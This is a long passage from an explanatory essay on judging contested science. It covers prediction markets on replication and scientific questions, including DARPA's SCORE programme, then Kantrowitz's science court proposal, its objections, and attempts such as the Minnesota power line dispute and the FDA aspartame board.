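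The rule and the markets made different mistakes, however, and a statistical model using both predicted better than either alone. So traders knew something besides the p-value, but gave the p-value too little weight. They also sometimes overlooked published evidence. A 1991 experiment suggested that asking people about their marriages first changes how satisfied they say they are with their lives. By 2005 a review of similar studies had shown that this result was unusual and that the real effect was much smaller. The contract on the experiment's replication still traded at 72 cents, and the replication failed.

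Academic training may not add much either. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a PhD in psychology predicted whether 27 prominent findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% when told how strong the original evidence was. The surveys of academics were right 66% of the time in the pooled data, though on a different set of studies.

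### The SCORE programme

Each of these projects covered a few dozen studies at most. The US defence research agency DARPA paid for a far larger test, Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), to look for cheaper alternatives to replication for judging which published claims deserve trust. It began in 2019, and its main results came out in April 2026. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part, and the claims came from 3,900 papers in 62 journals.

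Two teams collected human forecasts on about 3,000 of the papers. One, Replication Markets, ran ten rounds, each with a week of surveys and two weeks of trading on roughly 300 claims. Its traders used play money and competed for prizes. The other, repliCATS, had groups hold structured discussions of each claim and then combined the members' estimates with a formula.

Charles Twardy, who led Replication Markets, thought that 80 to 90% accuracy should be possible, partly because earlier markets had been one-off events that gave traders no feedback (Twardy 2021, in *Predicting replicability*, a blog post about the pooled study of the same name). *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares forecasts from two teams, Replication Markets and repliCATS, with 37 high-powered replications. Replication Markets had a median accuracy of 73%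 (range 68 to 76%), the same as in the pooled study, and repliCATS had a median of 68% (range 59 to 78%). Jones (2026), a reporter for *Nature*, gives an accuracy of 76 to 78% in her summary, but those figures are the two teams' best results.

Across 37 replications, the gap between 73% and 68% is two claims. A method that got 27 of 37 right could have a true accuracy of about 57% to 85%. The two teams tied on another measure, each rating a claim that replicated above one that did not about 76% of the time. The tie matters to anyone who wants reasons as well as a probability, because a discussion can leave a record of the reasons.

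Three more teams built software to make the same forecasts, one of them using a market of trading bots. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that all three systems failed to distinguish the claims that replicated from those that did not. The teams had designed the systems to predict human experts' judgements, and the forecasts modestly matched the overall spread of those judgements.

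Software forecasts improved over the two rounds of a public contest that the Center for Open Science opened in 2025. In the first round, ten teams forecast whether 132 claims would replicate, and none beat a Brier score of 0.25, the result of always answering 50%. In the second round, with 15 teams and 130 claims, every team's best model beat that score. About 78% of the claims that the models rated in the top fifth replicated, compared with about 33% of those in the bottom fifth. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that median accuracy in that round was 63%, up from 51%, and that the top models matched or beat earlier efforts.

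For the third round, the organisers switched from SCORE's claims to 41 claims about health behaviour, and only eight of the 15 teams beat 0.25. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that the teams had grown used to the higher success rates of the earlier rounds, compared with 46% in the new set. If so, their models had partly learned the success rate of one body of research, which did not apply to the new claims.

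Adding human traders to a market of AI agents may still help. Chakravorti (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, found that mixed markets matched or beat markets of AI agents alone, with a few exceptions.

### Questions without an original study

Replications are easier to forecast than most scientific questions because they have a set date and an agreed test, and about half of them succeed. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), part of SCORE, reports success for 151 of 274 claims, or 55%. Getting 73% of forecasts right takes some knowledge when outcomes split evenly, but someone who always says no will be right 95% of the time about events that happen 5% of the time. The replication record therefore provides very little evidence about whether traders can tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk, which is what a reader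 would want to know about forecasts of a catastrophe.

Traders betting on a replication can look up the original result and its p-value. They have done badly without that information. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* describes markets in which 39 participants bet on 22 new hypotheses in another DARPA programme, and it found little evidence that researchers could predict the results. The paper lists several possible reasons, including the small numbers, an unfamiliar type of statistical test and the missing p-values. *Prediction Markets for Science*, an online essay in favour of such markets, reports that people in the Many Labs 2 markets traded less and predicted much worse when asked how large an effect would be instead of whether it would appear. This is discouraging for AI, because many of the important questions are about the size of effects in systems that nobody has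 built yet.

Even forecasters who know the field well may struggle to find an event to bet on. *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* pointed out in 2009 that scientists usually come to agree on a hypothesis over years, through many imperfect tests. The paper suggests contracts on which of several hypotheses will best fit the outcome of a specific experiment, or on what results researchers will have published by a given date. Both would work only if the two sides could first agree on which experiment counts.

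A commenter on *Prediction Markets for Science* objected that science lacks the explicit rules and quick, unambiguous results of sport, and that replication is only the visible, tidy part of science. The author replied that researchers must already turn their ideas into something measurable to write a paper, so they have done much of the work of writing a contract. This is a fair answer for fields with established experiments, but it helps less where researchers disagree about what to measure.

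SciCast was an early attempt to run markets on open technical questions. George Mason University, where Hanson teaches, ran it from 2013 to 2015 with funding from IARPA, and the site shut down when the funding ended. Traders used play money to forecast developments in science and technology. They could also link questions, for instance by betting on one event on condition that another happened first. Twardy describes a formula that his SciCast team built to help traders choose how much to stake on these linked bets.

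The claims about LK-99 tested markets faster and more publicly. In July 2023 a South Korean team posted papers claiming that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Traders on Polymarket and on Manifold, a play-money site, were soon betting on whether other laboratories would confirm it. Prices rose in early August after a physicist in California posted calculations that enthusiasts took as support, and a Chinese laboratory posted a video of a fleck of the material apparently half-floating above a magnet. Neither the calculations nor the video showed zero resistance. Prices collapsed as laboratories made their own samples, found no superconductivity and traced the most striking measurement to an impurity, copper sulphide.

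Prediction markets on LK-99 showed opinion changing from day to day, long before any journal had reviewed the claim. But the price rose in early August because traders read too much into weak evidence, and only laboratory work corrected the mistake. Someone who checked the price during that rise would have been more misled than someone who only remembered that such claims usually fail.

Polymarket and Kalshi now list contracts on many scientific topics. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, which *Nature* first published in June 2026, compares a few of them with expert opinion. Traders and experts were closest on climate. Polymarket traders gave 2026 a 34% chance of becoming the hottest year on record and Kalshi traders gave it 32%, while climate scientist Zeke Hausfather's projections gave it 28%. Traders also gave a 16% chance that a quantum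 computer would crack a Bitcoin key by the end of 2027. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the market's timing was probably too optimistic, though he said that some specialists think it possible within a few years.

The gap between market prices and expert opinion was widest on disease. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in May, traders put the chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic in 2026 at 19%. The price later fell to 5%, with about $14 million traded. An infectious-disease researcher called the real chance "very, very low", and the epidemiologist Bill Hanage thought such bets reveal something about how the public feels. Richard Borghesi, who studies prediction markets at the University of South Florida, accepted that the markets can supplement other forecasts but warned that they are less informative when traders lack specialist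 knowledge. He also cautioned that a price may reflect the wording of a contract more than the science.

None of these contracts had resolved, so the article can show only that traders and experts disagreed, not who was right. Very low prices are also hard to interpret. In June, someone certain there would be no hantavirus declaration could pay 95 cents to collect a dollar at the end of the year, a return of about 5% before fees over seven months. Few people will bother, so the price of a bet on a declaration can stay above the probability that informed traders assign to it.

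### Who uses the prices

An accurate forecast makes no difference unless someone acts on it, and an essay in Asterisk (2026) argues that people seldom act on forecasts from prediction markets. Its author created Google's current internal prediction market, was later chief technology officer of Metaculus, and now runs FutureSearch, a start-up that provides AI forecasters. The essay finds that 6,797 of about 194,000 markets on Polymarket and Kalshi could be useful to someone making a decision. Sport accounts for roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, while sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections together account for over 80% of Polymarket's.

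Health questions have attracted little money and few readers. When Kalshi launched in July 2021, it listed weekly contracts on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, as experts had recommended. Trading averaged $8,000 per contract, and no hospital system or public health body seems to have adopted the forecasts. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one contract on whether German cases would exceed 35,000 in a week of December 2021 was trading at 3%, but it later paid out.

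The essay finds that market prices are more accurate in economics and policy, but it finds little sign that anyone needs them. For example, most of the money bet on economic news is on US interest rates, which financial futures already forecast. Journalists cite market prices in stories about wars, but the author had not seen a story that began with a market. Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts on health, technology and global risks over more than ten years, but they have had minimal effect on institutions. If that is right, making the markets bigger won't create a need for their prices.

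The evidence for accuracy is mixed. Higher trading volume went with better forecasts only in markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample. The useful markets became more accurate until early 2025 but have not improved since. The author could not compare the big exchanges with Metaculus or Manifold because they had too few questions in common. In a note, the essay mentions a 2025 finding by Roulston and colleagues that a market forecast the Atlantic hurricane season more accurately than other methods did, but this covered only the 2024 season.

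There are several replies to this argument, some of them from the essay itself. Energy traders and shipping companies had an obvious use for prices on the 2026 Iran war. Press coverage also makes a probability common knowledge, so people can bring it up at work without defending the source, and the author thinks this is the most likely way for markets to start influencing decisions. The large exchanges are still young, and gamblers' money may be building an audience that more serious traders will later serve. Private use is also hard to observe, since a company that reroutes a ship because of a price has no reason to announce it. The author also has a commercial interest in one of the essay's conclusions, that people will soon prefer to ask an AI system for forecasts.

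A commenter on *Prediction Markets for Science* objected that by the time scientists have defined a replication well enough to bet on, they have usually decided to run it, so they will soon know the answer anyway. A market would be more useful before that decision, when it could help them choose what to test. Dreber had similarly suggested, in a University of Innsbruck press release on the 2018 study, that markets could help scientists use their resources more efficiently.

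*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2025) describes a project in which researchers opened markets on 41 published experiments and used the prices to choose which ones to repeat. They had results for 26 of them. They had also surveyed the forecasters beforehand. Across the 41 experiments, the correlation between the average survey answers and the final prices was 0.90, so the survey alone would probably have led them to choose much the same experiments.

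## How a science court works, and the objections to it

Prediction market prices on LK-99 showed what traders expected, but not which arguments had persuaded them. A science court puts the arguments on the record. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz first proposed one in *Science* in 1967, and a White House task force turned his idea into a detailed procedure in 1976.

### Kantrowitz's three rules

Kantrowitz was concerned with what he called mixed decisions, which depend partly on new science and partly on politics or morals. Governments often have to make them before scientists agree. They usually took advice from a committee of scientists, and Kantrowitz had two complaints about such committees, according to Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*. Members often arrived with their minds made up, and they did not have to answer to the public for their advice. He proposed three rules:

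1. Separate the scientific question from the political and moral ones.
2. Separate the judge from the advocate, because someone who has argued for one option is not objective enough to decide between them.
3. Publish the result, so that other people can reuse the reasoning and hold the judges to account.

The article attracted little attention. Kantrowitz tried again in *American Scientist* in 1975, this time proposing that the advocates cross-examine each other to expose the weak points in each other's cases. He also wanted a standing group of distinguished people devoted to judging scientific disputes. Jurs points out that this made the idea more like a permanent court and less like a temporary advisory panel.

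Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University who had trained as a physicist and engineer, had meanwhile developed much the same idea. In *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993), he recalls how confusing the argument over nuclear power had become. The *New York Times* ran an advertisement in which hundreds of scientists opposed nuclear power and, on another day, one in which hundreds supported it. Mazur had noticed that the experts in such disputes did not address each other's arguments. He wanted a panel of scientific judges to determine whether one side was wrong or the evidence was ambiguous and, if it was ambiguous, whether more research could help.

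In 1976 President Ford's administration set up a task force to develop the proposal, with Kantrowitz as chairman and Mazur as a member. Kantrowitz called it the Institution for Scientific Judgment, but that February the journalist Daniel Greenberg called it a science court, which became its usual name. Kantrowitz's court would have had no legal power over anyone, but lawyers now also use the name for a court of law that hears only complex scientific cases. Jurs wants the US Congress to create one, and Sevier's *Redesigning the Science Court* discusses such proposals.

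### The task force's procedure

*Science* published the task force's interim report in August 1976. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the issue. The court takes a question that the government has to decide soon, where experts disagree about the facts, and picks out the factual questions within it.
2. Choose the advocates. Interested groups submit proposals for arguing each side, and the court selects from them much as a government agency selects a contractor. The task force called the advocates "case managers".
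3. Choose the judges and the referee. The judges, at least three of them, are scientists who have had no part in the dispute. They come from neighbouring disciplines, as Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal Retrospect Literature Review and Case Study*, explains, so that they can follow the evidence without having worked on the question. The referee has no stake in the outcome and runs the procedure.
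4. Exchange factual statements. Each advocate submits a list of factual claims with supporting documents, and the other side accepts or challenges each claim.
5. Negotiate the wording. The referee sets aside the claims that both sides accept and tries to narrow the differences over the rest.
6. Hold the hearing. The advocates argue over the remaining claims in public, present their evidence to the judges and cross-examine each other.
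7. Publish the report.

The report lists the claims that nobody challenged, the challenged claims with the judges' findings on them, and the questions that the judges had too little evidence to answer. Mazur thinks the list of unchallenged claims was the task force's most important addition to the earlier proposals, because it would be useful even if the debate never took place.

Kantrowitz wanted the court to establish the state of the scientific facts behind a controversial decision and leave the decision to others, so its report must not say what the government should do. *Contemplating a Science Court*, in The Scientist, gives the example of the Reagan administration's plan for a space-based shield against ballistic missiles. A science court could judge whether the shield was technically feasible and how its cost compared with that of alternatives, but not whether to build it.

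### Whether anyone can separate facts from values

Critics attacked the first rule before anyone had tried it. In a letter to *Science* in September 1976, Earl Callen doubted that a court could easily separate the facts from the rest of a dispute. Barry Casper argued that someone has to decide which factual questions are significant, and that this choice generally depends on political and value judgements. He also thought the separation was undesirable, because facts become important only when people consider them with everything else at stake. Jurs counts Dorothy Nelkin among the prominent critics who agreed. More recently, in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), Pamuk favours science courts but criticizes Kantrowitz's strict division between a first stage for facts and a later one for values.

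Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981), in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, reply that a court does not need to separate facts from values completely. It only has to remove the blatant value judgements, the ones on which the two sides differ. The factual statements can still contain values that everyone in the dispute shares or that are too subtle to affect a practical decision. For a nuclear power plant, the court could ask how many cancers a year the radiation will cause, leaving aside how many cancers people should accept in exchange for the electricity.

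They think the harder problem is that advocates word their claims so that nobody can refute them. Suppose an opponent of apple juice claims that drinking five gallons of it a year is harmful. To reject this, the judges would need evidence that apple juice has no effect on any form of illness or death, which is almost impossible to get. They would have to leave the question open, and readers might worry about apple juice for no reason. Similarly, an opponent of supersonic airliners suggested asking a science court whether the planes' exhaust would reduce the ozone layer by "up to 20 percent", a claim that even a tiny reduction would make true.

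Precise wording can also mislead. Someone might claim that people exposed to a certain dose of radiation will have "significantly" more colon cancers than people who weren't. By the usual convention, the claim fails if the p-value is 0.06, although that result would still suggest that the radiation was doing harm.

Mazur tried out the referee's job in a dispute over high-voltage power lines in New York State. Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, who worked at a veterans' hospital in Syracuse, believed that the electric and magnetic fields around the lines might endanger health. Four other experts had argued publicly that the fields were not hazardous. Mazur asked both sides for lists of disputed facts, but only Marino and Becker wrote one. Their first list made three claims:

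- The fields can cause biological effects in people.
- The fields around high-voltage lines are likely to do so.
- Nobody can show that any such effect is harmless.

Most of the other experts called these claims vague and untestable. "Biological effects" could mean almost anything, "likely" had no definition, and refuting the first and third claims would require proving that something does not exist.

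Marino and Becker then rewrote the list. They now claimed that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a 765-kilovolt line of a stated design would be more likely than unexposed people to differ in growth, biological stress, nervous and cardiovascular function, and behaviour. They named measures for each, such as weight, blood pressure and reaction time. A researcher could test these claims by comparing exposed and unexposed people.

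Two of the opposing experts found the new list specific enough to deny. A third still considered it almost impossible to judge. He wanted Marino and Becker to state the strength of the field and name every measure in advance, because otherwise they could respond to a negative result by proposing another. The fourth did not comment.

The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. Marino and Becker had thought that one opponent believed weak fields could not have biological effects, but he told Mazur that he did not believe this. The two sides had been arguing for three years with almost no direct contact.

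The same editing would help in the dispute over Anthropic. The claim "AI assistance probably caused much of the speed-up" is as hard to refute as anything on Marino and Becker's first list. A referee would press the advocate to replace "much" with a figure such as "at least half", specify the period, and say which company records would disprove the claim.

Mazur reports that neither this exercise nor later university hearings had serious trouble separating scientific questions from policy preferences. He is not neutral, since he helped design the procedure and refereed the power line exercise, and Marino and Becker co-wrote the main account of that exercise. But anyone can compare the two lists, and the second is much more testable, which is a good answer to Callen.

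The task force's procedure is a weaker answer to Casper, who objected to the choice of question. Besides health effects, opponents of the power lines objected to the forced purchase of farmland and to the nuclear plants the lines might encourage. A hearing on health effects alone could leave the impression that the lines should go ahead if they were safe. The procedure lets both advocates propose factual claims, which prevents one side from setting all the questions, but whoever selects the issue still decides what the argument is about.

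Rewording a claim can also hide a disagreement about values. Marino and Becker's third claim, that nobody could show the effects to be harmless, would matter more to a legislator who thinks a power company should prove its lines safe before building them than to one who thinks opponents should prove harm. The revised list dropped the claim because it was untestable. A court could deal with this by recording which studies nobody has done, which both sides could probably agree on, and leaving the government to decide who should bear the risk in the meantime.

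### Whether neutral judges exist

Richard Talbott saw a contradiction in how the court would choose its judges. He argued that anyone competent to understand a technical dispute has probably already formed firm views about it, so barring judges with views would exclude the people best able to judge. Nelkin also thought it impossible to find judges without a predisposition. Casper questioned why the court needed scientific judges, since the task force had simply assumed that existing decision makers could not weigh the evidence themselves.

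Kantrowitz's answer was to choose judges from a related discipline, who would know enough to follow the argument but be less likely to have taken a side. This works when the dispute is about methods that many fields share. A statistician with no opinion about power lines can tell whether a study of them compared similar groups of people. The approach works less well when the whole scientific community has taken sides, as with the petitions on nuclear power, or when only people who do the same kind of work can understand the evidence.

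The advocates may also reduce the effect of the judges' bias. In an experiment published in 1972, the psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and their colleague Allan Lind found that people who were biased about a case were less influenced by their bias when two opposing advocates presented the evidence. This supports Kantrowitz's combination of outside judges and cross-examination, although the people in the experiment were judging a legal case and had no scientific reputation to protect.

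### Whether advocates help to find the truth

Many scientists disliked the adversarial part of the proposal most. According to Jurs, critics argued that advocates care more about winning than the truth, that such hearings are extremely expensive, and that scientists do not establish facts this way. Abraham Sofaer called the method "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding the truth, because its rules protect fairness and neutrality rather than accuracy. Albert Matheny and Bruce Williams warned that the public might mistake a fair hearing for an accurate one and that the result could discourage further research.

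The usual defence of adversarial hearings is that two motivated opponents will find evidence that a neutral investigator would miss. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested this on 104 first-year law students. Each student played a lawyer in a case about a man who had stabbed a friend in a fight and claimed self-defence. The students bought facts from the experimenter, each costing more than the last, and then chose which to pass on to the judge.

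The researchers told half the students to win the case for a client and said that their pay depended partly on the verdict. They told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also varied what students believed about the opposing lawyer's role, and whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts for sale supported the student's side.

Students with a client investigated harder than students working for the court only when the evidence was against their side. When just 25% of the facts helped their side, they bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for students working for the court. When the evidence was balanced or in their favour, the difference was not statistically significant. The number of different facts that reached the judge did not differ reliably between the two systems. Pairs of opponents presented 18 or 19 between them, and pairs working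 for the court presented about 20.

The balance of the evidence changed. The table shows the share of facts that supported one party, A, first in the investigation and then in what the lawyers passed on.

| Lawyers | A's share when 50% of the facts found supported A | A's share when 25% of the facts found supported A |
|---|---|---|
| Both work for the court | 50% | 25% |
| A's lawyer works for A, the other for the court | 60% | 33% |
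| Each works for a client | 50% | 36% |

The 36% follows roughly from the number of facts each lawyer bought and passed on. When two lawyers with clients opposed each other, the one with the weak case bought 27.5 facts on average, of which about 7 were helpful. The one with the strong case bought 17, of which about 13 were helpful. Both passed on little except the helpful facts, so the judge saw about 7 on one side and 13 on the other, a ratio of less than two to one when the true ratio was three to one.

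Lind and colleagues point out that extra work by the losing side helps to correct the picture if the first facts the lawyers found were unrepresentative. But if those facts were representative, the judge will underestimate the stronger case. This is a serious risk for a science court, since many companies and campaigners would like a scientific question to look open even when the evidence mostly favors one side.

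In the middle row of the table, where one lawyer argued for a client and the other tried to be fair, the evidence shifted roughly ten percentage points towards the client, however strong the client's case was. A scientist who volunteers the weaknesses in their own evidence would be at a similar disadvantage against an opponent who never does.

The experiment left out some of the science court's protections. The students sat in separate cubicles and never questioned each other, whereas a science court has cross-examination, judges who can tell a good study from a poor one, and a list of agreed claims drawn up before the hearing. These protections should reduce the distortion, but the experiment cannot show by how much. Counting facts is also a crude way to measure evidence, since one large trial can outweigh a dozen weak studies. The experiment also does not support the claim that advocates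 turn up more evidence overall.

Thibaut and Walker themselves later argued that in disputes over conflicting interests, the parties should control the presentation of their own cases, because that produces the fairest outcome. When the aim is to find the truth, they thought a neutral decision maker should control the investigation as well as the verdict, and that on questions of science and technology this should be a scientist or a panel of scientists. Their argument supports the task force's choice of judges but counts against letting the advocates control the evidence.

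### How much authority a finding should have

The biologist and environmental campaigner Barry Commoner called the proposal "a very serious attempt to reintroduce authoritarianism in science." Other critics compared it to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and the trial of Galileo. At a task force meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976, some asked whether a little-known scientist would be able to challenge a supreme court of science. Nelkin expected readers to take the court's findings as definitive and overlook the qualifications. Some also worried that researchers with minority views would lose funding after a finding went against them.

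Mazur blames the name for much of this. *The New York Times* had illustrated the proposal with a cartoon of laboratory instruments in judges' robes. The proposal was more modest: according to *Proposed Science Court*, any finding would be valid only until new evidence arose. The court would also publish its reasons, so a dissenting scientist would know which argument to attack. But in practice, findings stay provisional only if somebody is willing to hold another hearing, and the old report may circulate for years before that happens.

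Some scientists feared that a science court would promote dissenters, whereas Commoner's side thought it would silence them. The experts who defended the New York power lines did not want to debate Marino and Becker in such a court. One of these experts said that a hearing might give Marino's arguments undeserved credibility, and another worried that an untested procedure could contradict established bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences.

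Both fears depend on the public listening to the court, as its supporters hoped it would. Mazur and colleagues wanted to reach people who had not yet taken a side, and did not expect a report to change the minds of those already fighting over an issue. If a science court found real grounds to doubt the safety of fluoride in drinking water, they wrote, people who had never been involved would probably join the opposition to it. A court with that much influence could do serious damage when it was wrong, so the critics' concern is valid even if the comparison with Galileo is far-fetched. Most of the risk comes from the judges' rulings. The list of accepted claims is the safest part of the report, because each claim on it is supported by experts who disagree about almost everything else.

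### A court without judges, and fact forums

By 1993 Mazur had decided that the judges were unnecessary. In the small trials he knew of, the advocates disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had expected. Nobody could resolve any of the claims still in dispute at the end, usually because suitable data did not exist, so a panel of judges would have had to report that it could not answer. He therefore proposed something closer to mediation, in which the advocates and a referee write down in clear language where they agree and disagree.

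Removing the judges avoids the problem of finding neutral ones. It also removes most of the worry about authority, because the court no longer rules against anyone, and makes the hearing cheaper and easier to repeat. But Casper's objection to the choice of question still applies, and the problem with advocates may get worse. Suppose a tobacco company's advocate in 1970 had refused to accept that smoking causes lung cancer. A panel of judges could have said that the evidence was against him, but a court without judges would have listed the claim as disputed, alongside questions that were truly open.

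Mazur's experience does not rule this out. He was generalizing from a handful of trials on subjects with little data, and the participants had less to lose than a company whose main product is under attack. A referee could limit the damage by publishing each side's evidence beside every disputed claim and asking each advocate what result would change their mind, so that readers could see if one side had no answer. Readers would still have to judge more of the evidence themselves than they would with a ruling, and they are usually the people least able to do so.

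The engineer K. Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, kept a panel but gave it a smaller role. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* he called his version of Kantrowitz's idea a "fact forum", which avoids the associations of a court. Each side begins by listing what it considers the key facts, in order of importance. A referee then guides both sides through argument, cross-examination and negotiation towards statements they can both accept. A technical panel then writes an opinion on the points still in dispute, describing what seems to be known and what is still uncertain. The forum publishes the arguments, the agreed statements and the panel's opinions, but gives no advice on policy.

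In the tobacco example, Drexler's panel could write that the evidence strongly supported one side, which Mazur's referee could not. But somebody would have to choose the panel, so Talbott's objection applies again. The ranked lists are useful in either version because they show when two sides agree on 40 trivial facts but disagree on the one that each ranked first.

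## What happened when science courts were tried

Nobody has run the 1976 task force's full procedure on a live dispute. The closest attempts are a failed negotiation in Minnesota, a board of scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a few university exercises, and a proposed climate hearing that the White House dropped.

### Why the federal test lapsed

Kantrowitz hoped that the Leesburg meeting of September 1976 would win support for a trial of the science court. About 250 scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters came. Mazur recalls that the anthropologist Margaret Mead, the proposal's best-known critic when she arrived, came to endorse a trial there. Accounts of the general mood differ. Jurs quotes both Kantrowitz, who saw an endorsement with notable exceptions, and a report in *Nature* that "nothing was really decided".

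By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had backed a trial. The task force had suggested that the National Science Foundation pay for it, and Kantrowitz thought money was the only obstacle left. That month Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president. Carter had said that scientific evidence needed to be evaluated more objectively, and Mazur did not find the Carter White House hostile. But it had other priorities, and the plans faded.

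The lapse is weak evidence about whether the procedure works. It does suggest that the support was shallow, since endorsing an experiment required nothing more of the scientific societies and no government department needed the result enough to keep the project going.

### The Minnesota power line

The best-known attempt to use a science court in a real dispute began the same winter. Two electricity cooperatives were building a high-voltage line across western Minnesota to bring power from a coal-fired plant in North Dakota. Farmers along the route objected to losing land and feared for their health. The new governor, Rudy Perpich, proposed a science court, but the parties never agreed on terms. The farmers wanted construction to stop during the hearing and wanted to argue about whether the state needed the line at all. The cooperatives already had their permits and had nothing to gain from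 either concession. Construction continued, protesters obstructed the crews, and in early 1978 Perpich sent about 200 state troopers to protect the work.

Barry Casper, the critic who had objected to the court's choice of questions, taught physics at Carleton College in Minnesota. He and his colleague Paul Wellstone, a political scientist who later became a US senator, wrote about the dispute in the *Hastings Center Report* in 1978. They saw it as mainly political because the farmers were asking who should bear the burdens of other people's electricity and who should decide. A hearing limited to health and safety would have left the argument to experts and set aside the farmers' main complaints.

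Kantrowitz replied in the same journal that December. According to Jurs, he reviewed why the court had not gone ahead and said that using the procedure, or merely suggesting it, had helped in other cases. He cited disputes over mammography and fusion reactors. Such claims are hard to check, because a dispute that calms down after someone suggests a science court might have calmed down anyway.

Because the hearing never took place, we can't tell whether Casper and Wellstone were right about its effects. But the negotiations exposed a practical gap in the task force's design, which has no rule for what happens to the disputed project during the hearing. If building continued, the power line might be finished by the time a report in the farmers' favor came out. If building stopped, the cooperatives would pay for every week of delay. A hearing on whether an AI model is safe to release would have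 the same problem.

### The aspartame board

The closest thing to a working science court met for three days in early 1980 to consider aspartame, an artificial sweetener developed by the drug company G.D. Searle and later sold as NutraSweet. The FDA had approved it in July 1974 for dry foods such as breakfast cereal and chewing gum, but James Turner, a consumer lawyer, and John Olney, a psychiatrist at Washington University in St Louis, objected. Olney had found that certain amino acids, including one in aspartame, damage the brains of laboratory animals.

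GAO's *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987), an investigation by the auditing arm of the US Congress, gives the fullest account of what followed. The objectors had a legal right to a hearing before an administrative law judge, who had a backlog of about six months. They gave up that right in return for a Public Board of Inquiry, a panel of three outside scientists. The FDA had never used this procedure. The hearing probably happened because the objectors had a legal right to one, so the FDA and Searle, unlike the Minnesota cooperatives, could not decline to answer them.

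The board took more than four years to meet. In 1975 FDA investigators found so many problems in Searle's animal research that the agency suspended the approval. UPI's *NutraSweet* reports that the investigators concluded the FDA had no basis for relying on the integrity of the company's data. The FDA and a group of university pathologists then audited 15 aspartame studies and decided that the errors were too small to change the results.

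To choose the board, the FDA's Bureau of Foods, which supported approval, nominated five people. Searle nominated five and so did the objectors. The acting commissioner took one from each list:

- Walle Nauta, a neuroanatomist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), from the Bureau's list. He chaired the board.
- Peter Lampert, a pathologist at the University of California, San Diego, from the objectors' list.
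- Vernon Young, a nutritional biochemist at MIT, from Searle's list.

Each party had put forward one of the three panelists, so no panelist had to prove that they were neutral. This is a practical answer to Talbott's complaint that competent judges will already have opinions. But Jasanoff (1993) notes in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* that critics still pointed to possible disciplinary and institutional biases on the panel.

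The FDA put three questions to the board. Could aspartame, alone or together with the amino acid glutamate, contribute to brain damage, intellectual disability or hormonal problems? Could it cause brain tumours in rats? Given the answers, should the FDA allow aspartame in food, and with what labels? Kantrowitz's rules would have excluded the last question because it was about what the government should do.

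### What the board found

On brain damage, the board sided with Searle and the Bureau of Foods. Both amino acids in aspartame can harm the brain at high enough levels in the blood, so the question was whether anyone would eat that much. The board took 34 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day as the intake of the people who eat the most aspartame. FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981) calculates that a 60-kilogram adult would need about six times that amount in one sitting, or 600 tablets, to reach the lowest danger level for phenylalanine, which was set to protect a fetus. The board also noted that ordinary protein contains far more of both amino acids. People with phenylketonuria, a rare inherited condition, have to limit phenylalanine, and the board thought a warning label would protect them.

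Brain tumours were harder. Olney had found the evidence for them in the FDA's own files while preparing for the hearing. In a two-year Searle study, rats on four different doses of aspartame had developed these numbers of brain tumours:

| Group | Rats | Brain tumours | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aspartame | 120 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Lowest dose | 80 | 4 | 5.0% |
| Second dose | 80 | 1 | 1.3% |
| Third dose | 80 | 5 | 6.3% |
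| Highest dose | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |

If aspartame causes tumours, higher doses should usually cause more of them, and the table shows no such pattern. But the board merged the two lower doses into one group and the two higher doses into another. The rates were then 0.8% for untreated rats, 3.1% for the lower doses and 4.4% for the higher doses, which looked like a steady rise. The rats that ate aspartame did have tumours more often than those that didn't, but this is only weak evidence. If 13 tumours were scattered at random among the 440 rats, the untreated group would have one or none about 9% of the time.

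Much therefore depended on how often such rats get brain tumours without aspartame. Olney cited studies that had found 49 tumours in 59,812 untreated rats, a rate below 0.1%. If that rate was right, even a few tumours were alarming. Searle had a second long study in which aspartame appeared harmless, but 3.5% of the untreated rats in it had brain tumours. The board called this rate "bizarre" and discounted the study.

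In October 1980 the board concluded that Searle's data did not rule out a cancer risk and suggested one at very high doses. It revoked the approval and asked for more animal studies.

### Why the commissioner overruled it

The board's decision would stand unless the head of the FDA overturned it. ACUS, a federal body that advises US agencies on procedure, explains that the board's judgements had the same legal status as an administrative law judge's initial decision, though Jasanoff describes them as merely advisory.

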